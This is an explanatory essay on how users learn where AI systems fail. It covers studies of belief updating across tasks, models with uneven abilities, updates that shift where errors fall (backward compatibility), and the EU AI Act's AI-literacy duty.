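A skin-cancer model does one job, whereas people use the same language model to correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people do all three tasks with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order. After each trial, they saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

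Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher. Optimistic people would give high estimates on every task, which could explain part of this link. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left participants' earlier estimates out of the calculation, so experience seems to have carried over too.

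Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict. A real model that does well on one task may well be better than average on others, so someone who knows nothing else about it has reason to use that evidence. But good grammar is weak evidence that a model can plan travel well, and users may not realize how weak it is.

Within each task, participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials. If the AI then gets three of ten answers right, the belief should fall to (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. Someone who learns at half that rate ends near 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30% on grammar. Even the ideal learner's estimate is still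 20 points too high, so ten trials are too few to correct a belief held this firmly.

In a later reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that this average combines two kinds of response. After feedback, 67.3% of the estimates did not change, and the rest moved by nearly the full Bayesian amount. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider. But if much of the feedback really had no effect, an instructor would do better to choose surprising examples, because estimates were more likely to change when the result was further from what the participant expected.

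### Models with uneven abilities

Researchers say AI has a "jagged frontier" because it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples in which people saw what a language model got right or wrong and guessed where else it would succeed. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the tasks people choose to give it. People may see its successes and trust it with questions it cannot answer.

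A later experiment found that people take some account of a model's errors but do not seem to mind much whether it makes them on easy tasks or hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

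Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The value of using the tool would have fallen much more, from 45 cents to 25, if its success rate had stayed the same in the new tasks, although success in those tasks also depended on participants' own instructions. Errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users can cope with an unusual pattern if it is clear enough to learn, much as people know that a calculator can multiply but cannot write. Their main comparisons used average bids, so they do not test resolution, which would require checking whether participants bid less for the particular kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

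For a general-purpose model, example-based teaching probably works best one task at a time. A law firm could test a model on the kinds of contracts the firm reviews and teach staff where the model does poorly. Staff would learn little from this about how well the same model does tax calculations, but they might apply the lessons there anyway.

### When an update moves the errors

Even accurate lessons about a model's errors can go out of date when a developer changes the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who learns to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now concern elderly patients, so the doctor has a less accurate idea of when to trust it than before.

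They tested this with an online game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and failed on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%.

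Under these payments, an update that improves the AI can reduce a trained user's earnings. A player who has learned Marvin's weak spot accepts the 80% of labels outside it and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update Marvin is wrong on 15% of objects, all of them where the player has learned to trust it. A player who keeps the old rule then accepts correct labels on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and earns an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

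In the experiment, an update that introduced new kinds of error made players do worse than they would have with no update, until they learned the new pattern. Players did better when the update only removed errors, for example by confining them to small blue squares.

Ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In one test predicting hospital deaths, retraining on more data improved overall performance, but compatibility was only 40%. Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty during training for errors the old model did not make. In the tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but achieving high compatibility could reduce it more.

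Users may not notice that they need to relearn a system after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding that merely telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures. Restoring trust this way is risky if the notice does not also explain where the new version fails.

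A refresher course should therefore concentrate on cases where what users learned before is now wrong. IntegrAI could find these cases, because it starts from users' present habits and looks for where they cause errors. An instructor would need to test the new version of the model and run IntegrAI again, treating what users learned from the last course as the habits to correct. Mozannar and colleagues did not test this, and a company whose supplier updates a model every few weeks might struggle to keep up.

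### What the EU's AI-literacy duty requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them, to address their staff's understanding of AI. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the article took effect in February 2025 and at first required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems.

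The EU has since weakened the duty. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that a November 2025 proposal would have replaced the requirement with encouragement. The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, still requires organisations to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

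Organisations must take into account what their staff already know and the context in which they will use the system. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to teach a general understanding of AI and to consider the risks of the specific system. The law does not require a standard course or certificate, but the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it causes harm, and recommends keeping records of training.

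General AI literacy differs from knowing one system's limits. A course on how image recognition works might teach a ship operator that such systems make mistakes, but not that the one on their ship does poorly in fog. The 20-hour course for physicians in Pakistan was also mostly about language models in general. US policy on autonomous weapons is more specific, since it requires operators to learn what their own system can and cannot do. Article 4 allows employers to teach this but does not require them to check whether staff can predict a system's errors.

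General AI literacy may not even make people more cautious. In Biswas and colleagues' three-task experiment, before seeing any of the assistant's answers, people who scored higher on an AI-literacy questionnaire expected it to be slightly more accurate than lower scorers did. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test staff on the system they will use.

The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends refresher training when systems change. To give this training, employers have to know where the new version fails, but Article 4 does not require the provider to tell them.
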